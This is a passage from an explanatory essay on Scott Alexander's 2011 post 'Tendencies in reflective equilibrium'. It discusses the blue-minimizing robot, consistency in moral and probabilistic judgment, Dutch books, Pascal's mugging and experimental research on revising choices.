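# "Tendencies in reflective equilibrium" and Carl Shulman's views on moral reflection

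## What is the post, and who wrote it?

*Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* is a short essay from July 2011 about what it means to have a preference when one's judgments conflict. Its author argues that people have tendencies to give certain answers or act in certain ways, rather than a fixed set of wants that an observer could infer from their behavior. When two tendencies clash, the one that a person still approves of after thinking it over is about as close to a preference as anyone gets.

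Scott Alexander published "Tendencies in reflective equilibrium" on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, on 20 July 2011. The date comes from a list of links under one of his earlier posts, *Trivers on Self-Deception*. Alexander is a pseudonymous American psychiatrist who studied philosophy as an undergraduate. He writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and previously wrote Slate Star Codex. According to the EA Forum's entry on him, he originally used the name Yvain on LessWrong.

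Carl Shulman did not write the post, though he has taken up neighboring questions in his own work. He is a researcher whose papers deal mostly with advanced AI, including a 2009 paper on machine ethics with Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton and a 2012 article with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on evolutionary evidence about how hard AI is to build. He also writes about philanthropy, migration and population ethics on his blog, *Reflective Disequilibrium*, which he began in March 2012 and whose name resembles the post's title.

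Scott Alexander wrote the essay under the name Yvain. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)* credits Yvain with a series of sixteen posts, of which this essay is the last. *The Library of Scott Alexandria*, a 2015 reading list by the LessWrong user RobbBB, includes it among Alexander's best posts. Alexander and Shulman were also posting under separate names that month. The archive on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, shows that on 12 July Shulman posted a follow-up on a study of extrasensory perception, and Alexander posted his essay on Trivers sixteen minutes later. The listing for 17 July also has posts by both. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists no LessWrong posts by Shulman in 2011, but this is weak evidence because it omits his posts from 12 and 17 July. Shulman did join the discussion below the essay, where another commenter cites him by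 user name.

### Reflective equilibrium

The term "reflective equilibrium" in the title comes from moral philosophy. A person is in reflective equilibrium when their judgments about particular cases fit their general principles, after they have adjusted each to the other.

Nelson Goodman was the first to describe the idea of reflective equilibrium, though not by that name, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked how anyone could justify a rule of inference in logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2003), he answered that we accept a rule because it fits the particular inferences we already think are good, and we reject a particular inference when it breaks a rule we refuse to give up. For example, a gambler might bet on red because black has come up six times in a row. The bet feels sensible until the gambler compares it with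 the rule that past spins do not affect the next one, because that rule accounts for many other judgments about dice and coins that the gambler does not want to abandon.

John Rawls applied the method to ethics, and named it, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about medical care. Suppose someone believes that a hospital should never ration treatment by age, for the same reason that it should never ration treatment by race: both traits are morally irrelevant. Then they notice that everyone ages, while nobody changes race. A policy that gives less treatment to the old therefore treats everyone alike if it applies across whole lives, but a policy that gives less to one race never does. So they may decide that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable. They still reject rationing by race, and can now better explain why. This explanation matters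 because coherence, as philosophers mean it here, requires some of a person's beliefs to support or explain others, as well as requiring that they not contradict each other.

Rawls admitted only what he called considered judgments, the ones people make when they know enough about the matter, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain from the answer. He also excluded judgments people make with hesitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's more recent *Reflective Equilibrium* reports Joseph Raz's objection that if the aim is to describe someone's moral capacity, leaving part of it out at the start seems self-defeating, and that the weakly held judgments will probably lose during reflection anyway. David Lewis was more permissive still. He regarded both intuitions and philosophical theories as simply opinions, which the philosopher's job was to bring into balance. Alexander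 is much closer to Lewis than to Rawls. His starting material includes answers that depend on how recently a person has eaten, and he relies on reflection to weed them out.

Philosophers also distinguish a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds the principles that best match their initial judgments and resolves the occasional exception. Two people can both succeed at this and end up as a utilitarian and a libertarian, and the method gives them no way to tell who is right. Rawls once compared the exercise to working out the grammar behind a native speaker's sense of what sounds correct. That grammar only describes the speaker, whereas in ethics people also ask whether they ought to hold the principles they find.

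Wide reflective equilibrium is far more demanding. The person has to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics. They must also be ready to give up their initial judgments, even firmly held ones. Ideally they would consider every principle someone might plausibly hold and every argument about it, though Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish.

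Alexander does not specify which version he means. His main example, a man who notices that he would punish a poor thief more harshly than a rich one, looks narrow because the man corrects his answer using a principle he already holds, without first surveying theories of punishment. Philosophers mostly use the method to explain when a person is justified in believing something, but Alexander also uses it to explain when one of a person's dispositions deserves to count as a preference. This is a claim about what people want, and it needs a separate argument.

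The term "reflective equilibrium" has another ambiguity, which has misled readers on LessWrong. Most philosophers use it for a state that can be temporary. The 2003 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly states that the equilibrium is not guaranteed to be stable, since a new argument may require further adjustments. Many LessWrong writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the site, have used the term for the final state a person would reach after considering every moral argument there is.

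A person can reach a temporary equilibrium on some question in an afternoon, but we don't know whether any given person has a final one. There might be several possible end points, if the outcome depends on the order in which the person met the arguments, or none, if the person would drift among a few positions forever. Alexander means the temporary kind. He writes of a tendency that has reached equilibrium "in your current state" and makes no prediction about where further reflection would lead.

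### The robot that shoots at blue things

The essay is the last in a series and tries to solve a problem raised in the first post, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. Alexander asks the reader to imagine a robot with a camera and a laser. It rolls forward, sweeping the camera around and measuring the color of what it sees. If the amount of blue passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser at the blue area and moves on. The program contains nothing else, but an observer would conclude that the robot's goal is to rid the world of blue things and call it a blue-minimizer.

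In a room with a gray projector that casts a blue hologram, the robot fires at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. It does the same on every visit. A machine that was trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world would destroy the projector. If someone fits the robot's camera with a lens that inverts colors, so that yellow things look blue, the robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it. It starts shooting at yellow things.

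Alexander then gives the robot human-level intelligence in a side module that cannot see or change the program. The robot now understands how projectors work, but it keeps shooting at the hologram. If it has concluded from its own behavior that its goal is to destroy blue things, the lens may horrify it, because it will know that it is shooting yellow things and wonder why it can no longer find the willpower to destroy blue ones. Alexander means the robot to resemble a person who sincerely intends to study a language but never opens the book.

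Alexander thinks the first mistake was calling the robot a "blue-minimizer". The robot, he writes, is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A utility-maximizer has a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and it chooses whichever action it expects to score best. The robot doesn't score outcomes. Someone could write a more complicated utility function to fit its behavior, such as one that penalizes whatever currently registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander calls this overfitting a curve, because a formula with enough special terms can match any record of behavior without showing what the robot is trying to do. There may well have been a real goal behind the robot's design. Perhaps the Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. But that goal would belong to the department, and the robot's code doesn't contain it.

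At the end of that post Alexander promised to go through behaviorism and some philosophy of mind, and then to explain why people feel as if they have goals and preferences "and what to do about them". The posts in between mostly make the human case look worse. A typical one covers the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, who proposed that the conscious mind takes a sanitized version of what happens in the rest of the brain and makes a flattering story out of it, because people who believe their own excuses are better at convincing others. If that is even partly right, people's accounts of their own motives are weak evidence about what moves them. That is also a problem for any theory that relies on conscious approval, including the one in the final essay. Alexander is aware of this, and suggests there that people endorse ideals like consistency and fairness largely because doing so is socially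 useful.

Several readers doubted that the robot is a fair model of a person, since people at least sometimes choose actions for their results. Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, replied in the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* that this helps less than one might hope. He described a second robot that behaves like the first but has a goal. It models the world as a flat grid of colored cells, and its goal is to have as few blue cells as possible. Since the real world is not such a grid, it is unclear what would satisfy that goal in reality.

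Another commenter answered that people, unlike either robot, can be asked what they want. A person can reply that they are unsure and would like to defer to a smarter version of themselves. This is close to what LessWrong writers call value extrapolation, which means working out what a person or group would value if they knew more and had reflected longer. This commenter understood extrapolation as putting the question to whatever system the person would trust to answer it, rather than inferring a goal from the person's habits and pursuing it more efficiently. A third participant objected that a robot could give the same thoughtful reply and then go straight back to shooting at blue. The objection has some force. Unless the reply influences what the robot does, it is hard to see why it should be better evidence of the robot's wants than the shooting is.

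Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that value extrapolation could guide a powerful AI. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would work out what human beings would wish for if they knew more and had thought for longer, and it would act on the wishes that agree. CEV relies on reflection much more than Alexander's essay does, because it depends on what people would eventually conclude and whether their conclusions would be compatible. Alexander considers one person sorting through their current tendencies, and he doesn't discuss AI.

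One commenter under *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* brought up CEV anyway, to criticize its starting point. CEV begins with human minds as they are when somebody switches on the AI, so it inherits whatever evolution and historical accident have left in them. The criticism also applies to Alexander's proposal, because the reflecting person he describes can judge a tendency only by other tendencies, which have the same history.

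## How does the post get from tendencies to a preference?

Alexander opens *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* with a man called Bob, who is asked how long a homeless man should spend in prison for stealing $1,000. Bob suggests ten years. After he has forgotten the conversation, someone asks him the same question about a hedge fund manager who stole $1,000,000, and he suggests five. Per dollar stolen, he has punished the homeless man 2,000 times as harshly. If he forgets both questions and is asked again, he gives the same answers, so they are not slips.

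Then somebody shows Bob both answers together. He might stand by them and say that poor people deserve heavier penalties, but Alexander thinks he is more likely to admit he was prejudiced and give a longer sentence for the larger theft. Nothing had kept his two answers consistent until then. If Bob had remembered the first answer while giving the second, he would have noticed the problem and adjusted.

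An equation could reproduce the answers Bob gave before anyone confronted him. Alexander imagines a long one, with terms for the thief's net worth and the amount stolen, but also for how much Bob has eaten in the past six hours and whether his local team has just won the pennant. Even if it predicted Bob perfectly, Alexander would be reluctant to call it a preference. Bob would be horrified to see it and would have brain surgery to get rid of it if he could, after which nobody would be choosing sentences by that formula. It would be odd to treat something he wanted this way, because a person who stops wanting a thing is usually less likely to bring it about. The equation resembles the overfitted goals that an observer could invent for the blue-minimizing robot.

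Alexander therefore describes Bob as having several tendencies. One makes him say "ten years" when he hears about the homeless man, and another makes him say "five years" when he hears about the fund manager. Others push him toward consistency, fairness and compassion. When Bob thinks about it, he endorses his tendency toward fairness but not the one that made him so hard on the homeless man, so he can change his answers until they look fair to him.

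The outcome depends on how strongly Bob endorses each tendency, which may have little to do with how strongly each one affects his behavior. One commenter described a person who slaps himself by reflex whenever he sees the color red. He has decided that he shouldn't, but he can't get rid of the reflex. If a tendency only had to persist after reflection to reach equilibrium, the slapping would count as a preference. Alexander's definition makes sense only if the person must also still approve of the tendency.

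Alexander counts a tendency that passes this test as nearly a preference, but it still won't motivate anyone automatically. He says that people can motivate themselves toward it "obliquely". He doesn't give an example, but the language student who never opens the book might pay a teacher in advance. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, but in Alexander's sense a person could have a preference for years and never act on it, because the tendency that survived reflection might only be a tendency to give a certain answer when asked.

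### Do people revise judgments that clash?

Alexander says that Bob's case is not far from what researchers have observed, but he doesn't cite any research. His guess about the mechanism is that Bob imagines the crime, notices how unpleasant it feels, and picks a sentence that feels about equally unpleasant. There is decent evidence for something like this. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, describe earlier work in which people set punitive damages, the extra money a court makes a defendant pay as punishment, in 28 imaginary lawsuits. A simple formula predicted the awards well:

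punishment in dollars = outrageousness of the behavior × severity of the harm × translation factor

The translation factor is what a person uses to convert a degree of outrage into a dollar amount. People tend to agree about how outrageous a case is, but their translation factors vary enormously.

For a new experiment, the researchers recruited 1,035 people in Travis County, Texas, who were eligible for jury service. Each participant judged one lawsuit against a large company, then read a second, compared it with the first and judged it too. One lawsuit in each pair involved a physical injury, such as a child who needed hospital treatment after a safety cap failed. The other involved a financial loss, such as a company selling repainted cars as new. Most participants set an award in dollars, and the rest used a rating scale. The median award, averaged over three injury cases, was $1 million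 when people judged the injury case on its own and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial one. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly.

Sunstein and colleagues think that people judge an isolated case against others of the same kind. We call an eagle large and a cabin small because we compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. People likewise compare a case in which a failed safety cap hurt a child with other injury cases. They remember that hurting a child is worse than cheating a leasing agency only when they see a financial case beside it.

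A commenter under Alexander's post had much the same idea about Bob. Thinking about a fund manager makes a million dollars seem modest, and thinking about a homeless man makes a thousand seem like a lot, so Bob might give those answers without particularly disliking homeless people. This explanation is compatible with Alexander's argument, which only requires that Bob's answers depend on something Bob would not endorse.

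Another commenter, who worked at a hedge fund, admitted to picturing the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the manager sitting at a spreadsheet. This is more awkward for Alexander, because if Bob pictures the same thing, he is giving ten years for armed robbery and five for fraud, and those answers may not conflict. Bob could defend them by explaining what he had imagined, or he could decide that his prejudice lay in imagining the gun. Either way, we need to know what Bob thought he was judging before we call him inconsistent.

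Participants in the Texas experiment also never went back to their first answer, which is the step that matters most to Alexander. The experiment shows that a comparison changes the judgment people make next, but not that they would withdraw the earlier one. Sunstein and colleagues were doubtful about reflective equilibrium. They suspected that people have no consistent system of moral intuitions underneath their answers and construct many of their preferences on the spot. But they also thought that people are good at making closely related judgments consistent and bad at doing so across their whole outlook. Bob's judgments of the two thefts are about as closely related as judgments get, so these doubts mainly count against the idea that he could bring all of his moral views into equilibrium.

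Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested revision directly, using gambles for real money. They first offered 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, some general rules for choosing. Transitivity, for example, requires you to choose A over C if you choose A over B and B over C. Participants could have a rule determine a choice or make it themselves. For each of six standard rules, about 85% wanted to use the rule, while only about 10% wanted to use a deliberately perverse version, such as one that requires choosing C over A.

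The participants then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had found to trip people up. Those who had selected a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict between a rule they had selected and the choices they had made, and let them change the rule, the choices, both or neither. There were 468 conflicts involving the standard rules:

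| What the participant did | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% |
| Gave up the rule and kept the choices | 13% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% |
| Made some other change | 3% |

This is close to what Alexander expects of Bob. People had endorsed a principle, saw that their behavior didn't match it, and usually sided with the principle when they resolved the conflict. But they left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved. On Alexander's account, those people had no preference on the point, or at least not yet. Some may just have been tired. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to review, people left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last.

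Later results are less favorable. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter online study with 500 people and one of the harder rules. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 24%. Participants treated the perverse version of that rule almost the same way, which suggests that much of this editing was confusion or a habit of following rules. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalyzed the original data and ran a replication with 451 people. They found evidence that people see their violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, one of them transitivity.

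Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed the design in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They dropped the perverse rules, which may have made the standard ones look better by contrast, and let everyone revise, including people who had never selected a rule. They also laid out the gambles so that participants could see what they might regret. In one pair, the gamble with the better overall odds sometimes pays nothing when the other would have paid €30, and a person might knowingly break a rule to avoid that disappointment. Of the violations the researchers could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

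Alexander's definition can accommodate both results, since someone who drops the rule and keeps the choice has also reached an equilibrium. His prediction that Bob will side with fairness is less secure, although gambles are a poor substitute for prison sentences. The more serious worry is that whether people keep the rule or the choice seems to depend partly on how the experimenter sets up the question. The studies differ in several ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered. But if presentation does affect how strongly people endorse a principle, endorsement has some of the instability that disqualified Bob's original answers. That would be a problem even for a claim limited to Bob's current state, because his equilibrium might last only until someone put the question differently.

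### Why "tendency" and not "intuition"?

Philosophers usually describe reflective equilibrium in terms of intuitions or considered judgments, and a commenter asked what Alexander gained by writing about tendencies. He might have meant that people should take their habits into account when they reflect, as well as their intuitions, but that seemed unlikely, since he had earlier argued against negotiating with the unconscious. Or he might have meant that whatever habits remain after reflection are preferences, in which case the man who slaps himself would want to be slapped.

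Alexander replied that he had no particular agenda. To him, "intuition" implies a belief, such as the belief that people who steal more deserve punishment, while "tendency" implies only an action, such as saying "five years" when somebody asks. He avoided words that imply beliefs because he wasn't sure about them.

Avoiding the word "belief" is a reasonable precaution for Bob's first answers, which might come from hunger as much as from any view about theft. But when "Tendencies in reflective equilibrium" explains how editing works, it has the reader endorse "the belief that rich people should not get lighter sentences". The word seems hard to avoid there, because Bob can't recognize that ten years and five years conflict unless he thinks something about how sentences ought to relate to thefts. A mere disposition to say certain numbers wouldn't be enough.

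Another commenter objected that people can know what they prefer before they have any stable tendency. If you can already tell what you would conclude about a question after thinking it over, you don't need to wait for the tendency to appear. Some decisions also come up only once. A person deciding whether to give a kidney to a sibling has no record of similar choices but may still be quite sure what they want.

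Alexander's definition can accommodate the kidney case if a tendency can exist before anyone acts on it, as a glass is fragile before it breaks. The commenter partly conceded this, suggesting that the relevant tendency might be a tendency to weigh certain considerations. Cases where someone knows their future verdict are harder to reconcile with the definition. If Bob is confident that a week's thought would make him favor shorter sentences for everyone, but his current tendencies don't favor them, then by the definition he has no such preference. Yet it would be strange for him to ignore what he expects to conclude.

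### Would another route have led somewhere else?

Someone who gives weight to what they would conclude later is moving toward idealizing subjectivism, the metaethical view that something is valuable for a person because they would want it or approve of it under ideal conditions of reflection, which often include knowing all the relevant facts. Alexander also trusts considered attitudes more than raw ones, but he needs only the person as they are, with whatever they happen to know. He also claims less for the result, which is roughly a preference and doesn't settle what is valuable.

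The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has treated idealizing subjectivism as something like his best guess, but he objects that there are many ways to idealize a person and perhaps no reason to prefer one over another. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. Should the ideal version of an altruist have read it? Before reading it, the altruist would call it brainwashing, but afterwards they would call it enlightening. Carlsmith credits Shulman with a similar example, in which people who spend time in a bliss-inducing machine come to regard it as the highest good. Two versions of a person might also end up with different values if they read and experienced all the same things in a different order.

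More information about the world doesn't settle which version to trust, because on this view there is no independent truth about value for either to get right. The person's present opinions about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. Letting the ideal version choose the procedure is circular, because finding out what that version would choose already requires a procedure. Carlsmith allows that different ways of reflecting might converge, or at least agree on enough to be useful. For example, he thinks few plausible versions of himself would end up devoted to eating bricks.

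Most of this is a problem only for someone who needs a final equilibrium. Bob has a view of the two thefts today, even if reading a different book last year would have given him another. But Carlsmith also asks why a person's desires about their own desires should overrule the others, and one could likewise ask Alexander why Bob's approval should count for more than his habits. Alexander mostly answers that this is the best anyone can do. His surgery example adds a little support, because Bob's sense of fairness would lead him to remove the equation, but the equation wouldn't lead him to remove his sense of fairness.

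The route people take can matter even when they start from the same place. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a computer simulation in which ten agents each accept or reject imaginary cases. A case is a string of yes-or-no features. An agent's rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can move the central case, change the limit, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision.

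For example, suppose two agents share a rule that accepts yes-yes-yes-no and anything that differs from it in at most one feature. Both feel they should also accept no-yes-yes-yes, which differs in two. One agent moves the center of the rule to no-yes-yes-no, and the other moves it to yes-yes-yes-yes. Both rules now cover no-yes-yes-yes, but only the second covers yes-yes-no-yes. The agents started with the same rule and the same intuition, and each made a reasonable repair, but they now disagree.

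The simulation guaranteed that each agent would reach some equilibrium. When the ten agents started with different rules, they typically reached close to ten different equilibria. Starting with the same rule helped them converge, but they diverged more as they had more intuitions, because they could resolve each conflict differently. They did well at reaching a shared equilibrium only when Baumgaertner and Lassiter also had them consider the cases in the same order, handle conflicts in similar ways and agree on which features mattered most.

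None of this counts against Alexander's claim about a single person, since all ten agents had reached equilibrium by their own standards. It matters more for his suggestion that reflective equilibrium is probably the best we can do in justifying our motivations. If Bob learned that hearing the same cases in another order would have led him to a different view, he might reasonably feel less sure that his own was justified.

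The simulation may exaggerate the problem. Its agents can never reconsider a case they have already sorted, which helps each of them settle but could also lock in early differences. Real people do reconsider, as Bob does. The agents also never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that they would agree more often if they did. But talking seems to have limits. In the mock jury research that Sunstein and colleagues describe, different juries hearing the same case sometimes set punitive damages that differed by a factor of 100 or more, even after deliberating.

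## Does reflection require consistency?

Alexander treats consistency as one more tendency, which people probably endorse because it is socially useful. For example, a police chief who jails one thief but releases another who is his friend, and explains that he doesn't value consistency very much, will soon lose his job.

Looking consistent would be enough to keep the job, though. In a footnote to *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, Alexander uses Trivers's theory of self-deception to predict that people who benefit from two contradictory ideas will consciously deny the contradiction, so that they keep both benefits and still seem consistent. He jokes that rationalists, as many LessWrong readers call themselves, are annoying because they tell people they can't do this. Such self-deception is also a problem for reflection. Bob corrected his two prison sentences once somebody compared them,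 but he had nothing to gain from either. Someone with a stake in both might make the same comparison and see no conflict.

One reader of the post thought that valuing consistency was silly. If a court jails one thief and frees another, people object because they think thieves belong in jail, or because they think thieves don't. The inconsistency only lets a critic show that something has gone wrong without knowing what. This argument fits Bob fairly well, since he regrets the prejudice itself. It works less well for beliefs about chance, where two estimates can each be reasonable alone but cannot both be right.

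### The Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to a person, that together guarantee that person a loss. Alexander's example uses a weighted coin. Someone gives heads a probability of 2/3 (he writes 66%) and gives tails 2/3 as well. A bookmaker offers this person a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails. By the person's own estimate, the bet is fair:

2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $2 = $0

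The second bet is the same with heads and tails reversed, so it looks fair too. Anyone who takes both loses $1 however the coin lands:

| Result | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +$1 | −$2 | −$1 |
| Tails | −$2 | +$1 | −$1 |

Each bet amounts to paying $2 for a ticket that is worth $3 if the coin lands the right way. With both tickets, the person has spent $4 to collect $3. If they had given each side a probability of 1/3, the bookmaker could have bought both tickets from them for $1 each and collected the $3. Only probabilities that add up to 1 are safe against both tricks. Alexander sets up the bets correctly but, as a commenter noticed, swaps the two debts in his last line, which leaves the person with the impossible probabilities a dollar richer.

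Alexander then points out that a Dutch book works only on people who bet as their beliefs imply. Someone who gives heads a probability of 2/3 could refuse the first bet, and even a better one that risks $1.50 to win $1, which by their own estimate would gain them about 17 cents on average. A bookmaker can't get money out of such a person. Imagining himself as one, Alexander writes, "I am literally too stupid to be tricked effectively". He thinks people manage this all the time, even though anyone who knew which bets to refuse would seem to know enough to correct their probabilities.

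A commenter replied that people who refuse the better bet either have a rule against gambling or don't really believe the 66% figure. Others thought that a person could hold contradictory beliefs and might bet according to one they hadn't stated. Such a person might act as if the chance were 2/3 on the first bet and 1/3 on the second.

Two readers offered people favorable bets. One offered a man a coin flip, staking $15 against the man's $10. The man refused, though the bet was worth $2.50 to him on average. The reader then proposed a bet that the man would win three times out of four, worth $8.75 to him on average. The man said he would accept, but declined when he heard the offer was real, because he would feel bad whether he won or lost. The other reader found someone who disliked gambling but was willing to risk $1 to win $1.50. These are only two anecdotes, but a rule against gambling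 explains them better than disbelief in the odds does, since few people doubt the odds of a coin flip.

Such a rule protects a person's money only from bets she recognizes as bets. A farmer who assigns a probability of 2/3 to a wet summer and 2/3 to a dry one might never gamble, but she might buy two insurance policies, one for each kind of summer, that each cost $2,000 and pay $3,000. If every summer counts as either wet or dry, she pays $4,000 to get $3,000. Alexander is right that inconsistent people can avoid exploitation, but they may have to turn down many ordinary transactions.

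### Pascal's mugging

Alexander's own reason for doubting that consistency is always best is Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to destroy an enormous amount of utility, a measure of how good an outcome is, unless you hand over $5. Suppose there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance, or one in a hundred billion billion, that the stranger can and will do it, and that the harm would come to 10³⁰ units. The expected harm is the chance multiplied by the size:

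10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰ units

If $5 is worth five units to you, paying seems to prevent two billion times as much expected harm as it costs. If you lowered your estimate of the chance to 10⁻⁴⁰, the stranger could raise the threat to 10⁵⁰ units, and the expected harm would again be 10¹⁰ units.

Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging* explains why the usual formal versions of Occam's razor don't guarantee the obvious solution, which is for a threat to become less probable in proportion to its size. These versions give a hypothesis a lower starting probability if it takes a longer computer program to describe, but they ignore how long the program would run and how much memory it would need. A very short program can specify a very large number. In Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. Adding an arrow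 makes the threat vastly larger but barely lengthens its description, so it barely lowers the probability.

Alexander thinks he must give up one of three beliefs: that multiplication works, that he shouldn't pay, or that he should always be consistent. He calls consistency "the weakest link in the chain". He doesn't argue for that choice, but his earlier points make it understandable. He suggested that people value consistency for social reasons, and that the Dutch book threatens only people who already act consistently. By contrast, multiplying a harm by its probability is a sensible way to think about insurance, and most people feel sure they shouldn't pay.

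A reader's friend tried a milder version on a stranger, telling him that if he paid $5 now, $50,000 would appear on his doorstep the next day. The $5 was all the man had and he needed it to get home, but he nearly handed it over, and stopped only when the reader burst out laughing. He said afterwards that the logic had made sense to him.

A critic of the post objected that "if you're right then you must be consistent", though discarding beliefs at random until the rest agree doesn't make anyone right. If consistency doesn't matter, there is no obvious reason to give up any of the three beliefs. The critic accepted that people with limited time must rely on rough rules that sometimes conflict, but thought this didn't excuse inconsistency once someone had carefully recalculated a fully specified problem.

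That is hard to dispute for the coin, because there are facts about how often it lands heads, but it is less clear for values. Carlsmith raises a related puzzle about people who think there is no independent moral truth but go on inquiring as if there were. He calls it map-making with no territory. Two of a person's wants can conflict without either being false, unlike two maps that put a river in different places, at least one of which must be wrong.

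Other readers tried to keep consistency and find the fault elsewhere. One brought up a LessWrong dilemma about whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a dust speck in the eye of each of an astronomical number of people. Adding up the harms implies that the specks are worse, but many utilitarians hesitate to choose the torture. This reader thought they still expect there to be a better, consistent theory that they would endorse if somebody found it. That attitude is reasonable if they keep looking for the theory, but it could become an excuse for rejecting any conclusion they dislike.

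The starting probabilities might be at fault instead. The EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* describes a rule under which the chance that someone will have the power to affect 10ⁿ people is roughly 1 in 10ⁿ. A threat to 10³⁰ people then has a probability of at most about 10⁻³⁰, so the expected number of victims is at most about one, however many people the stranger threatens. Doubts about the stranger's honesty lower it further. A reader of Alexander's post favored a similar answer from the economist Robin Hanson, which relies on how unlikely you are to be the one person who decides the fate of so many others. Another reader objected that the stranger could threaten kittens instead of people.

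A cruder solution is to ignore every probability below some threshold. As the EA Forum's entry points out, whether you ignore a risk may then depend on how you describe it. If the threshold is one in a million, you would ignore a danger with a one in two million chance of happening each day, but not if you described it by its chance of happening over a year, which is about 1 in 5,500.

Several readers argued that the stranger might just as easily hurt people because you paid, perhaps out of contempt for cowards, so the two possibilities cancel out. But they would have to cancel almost exactly, because paying would prevent an expected 100,000 units of harm even if it lowered the probability of the catastrophe by only 10⁻²⁵.

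### Shulman's reply

Someone in the thread wondered how many $5 payments they would get by trying the mugging on LessWrong. Shulman answered that the last attempt, by a user called TimFreeman, had brought in none. He added that no plausible assumptions make paying better than other uses of the money. Another commenter credits Shulman by name with the report about TimFreeman. A longer comment in the thread is probably also Shulman's, because his short reply recommends a discussion that the longer one links to.

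The first argument in the longer comment is that a person's utility is probably bounded, if they have a utility function at all, so there is a limit to how much any outcome can matter to them. The mugger might conceivably be able to provide a huge number of happy years of life, but how much you care about those years doesn't grow without limit as their number does. Suppose that no outcome can change your utility by more than 10⁹ units. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of the worst possible outcome then lowers your expected utility by at most 10⁻¹¹ units, far less than the five you would lose by paying, however many people the mugger threatens.

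If your limit is very high, say 10³⁰ units, the original calculation applies again, and paying is worth 10¹⁰. But if such vast value is attainable, giving money to an obvious fraud is an unlikely way to attain it. The comment gives no figures, but suppose that spending the $5 on research has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of securing the same 10³⁰ units. The research is worth 10¹⁵, or 100,000 times as much as paying the mugger. Raising the limit to 10⁵⁰ increases the value of both options by the same factor, so research is still worth 100,000 times as much.

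Each step has a drawback. Suppose you score an outcome with *n* happy lives as *n* / (*n* + 1,000,000), so the score approaches 1 but never reaches it. Nine million lives score 0.9, so you would choose nine million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of any number of lives, however large, and an 11% chance that nobody survives. Someone who thinks each additional life matters as much as the last will find this unacceptable.

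Under the second step, you don't give the mugger the $5, but you may spend it on some other long shot. One reader made a cruder version of this argument, saying you should save the money for a mugger who offers more. Another reader called this an excuse, because nobody keeps money for that reason. Research is a better alternative than a second mugger, but most people would refuse the first mugger without having any alternative in mind.

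Even so, either step would be enough to answer Alexander's example. His three beliefs are incompatible only if paying has the higher expected utility, which he assumes. One reader accepted all three (multiplication works, he shouldn't pay, and he should be consistent) and said the mistake is thinking that multiplication implies he should pay. Pascal's mugging is therefore weaker evidence against consistency than Alexander suggests. It is better evidence that people can reasonably reject a conclusion before they know what is wrong with the argument for it.

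### Why seek equilibrium at all?

A commenter asked why Alexander attacks consistency and then recommends reflective equilibrium. If seeking equilibrium is just how people seek consistency, someone who doesn't care about consistency has no reason to seek equilibrium.

Alexander's best answer is that he never abandons consistency altogether and only denies that it is the best course in every situation. A person can strongly endorse consistency and still endorse something else more. They could then fix the conflicts that bother them and leave Pascal's mugging unresolved, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did with more than a third of their conflicts.

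But Bob could ask for the same exemption for his two prison sentences. The objection would be that this is unfair, and fairness here largely means treating similar thefts alike, which is consistency applied to punishment. Alexander's main example therefore relies on a good deal of consistency, and his only test of when consistency should give way is how strongly the person endorses whatever conflicts with it.

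Alexander returned to the problem in 2022, in *Book Review*, his essay on *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill argues that people should care much more about the distant future, and in one chapter he asks whether it is good to create additional happy people. Alexander goes through an argument that starts with World A, where five billion people all have a happiness of 100, the highest possible. A score of 0 means not caring whether you live or die. World B adds another five billion people at 80, without making the first group less happy. World C has the same ten billion people, all at 95, so it is more equal than World B and happier on average. Repeating these steps eventually leads to a world with a trillion people at 0.01, even though every step looked like an improvement. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion.

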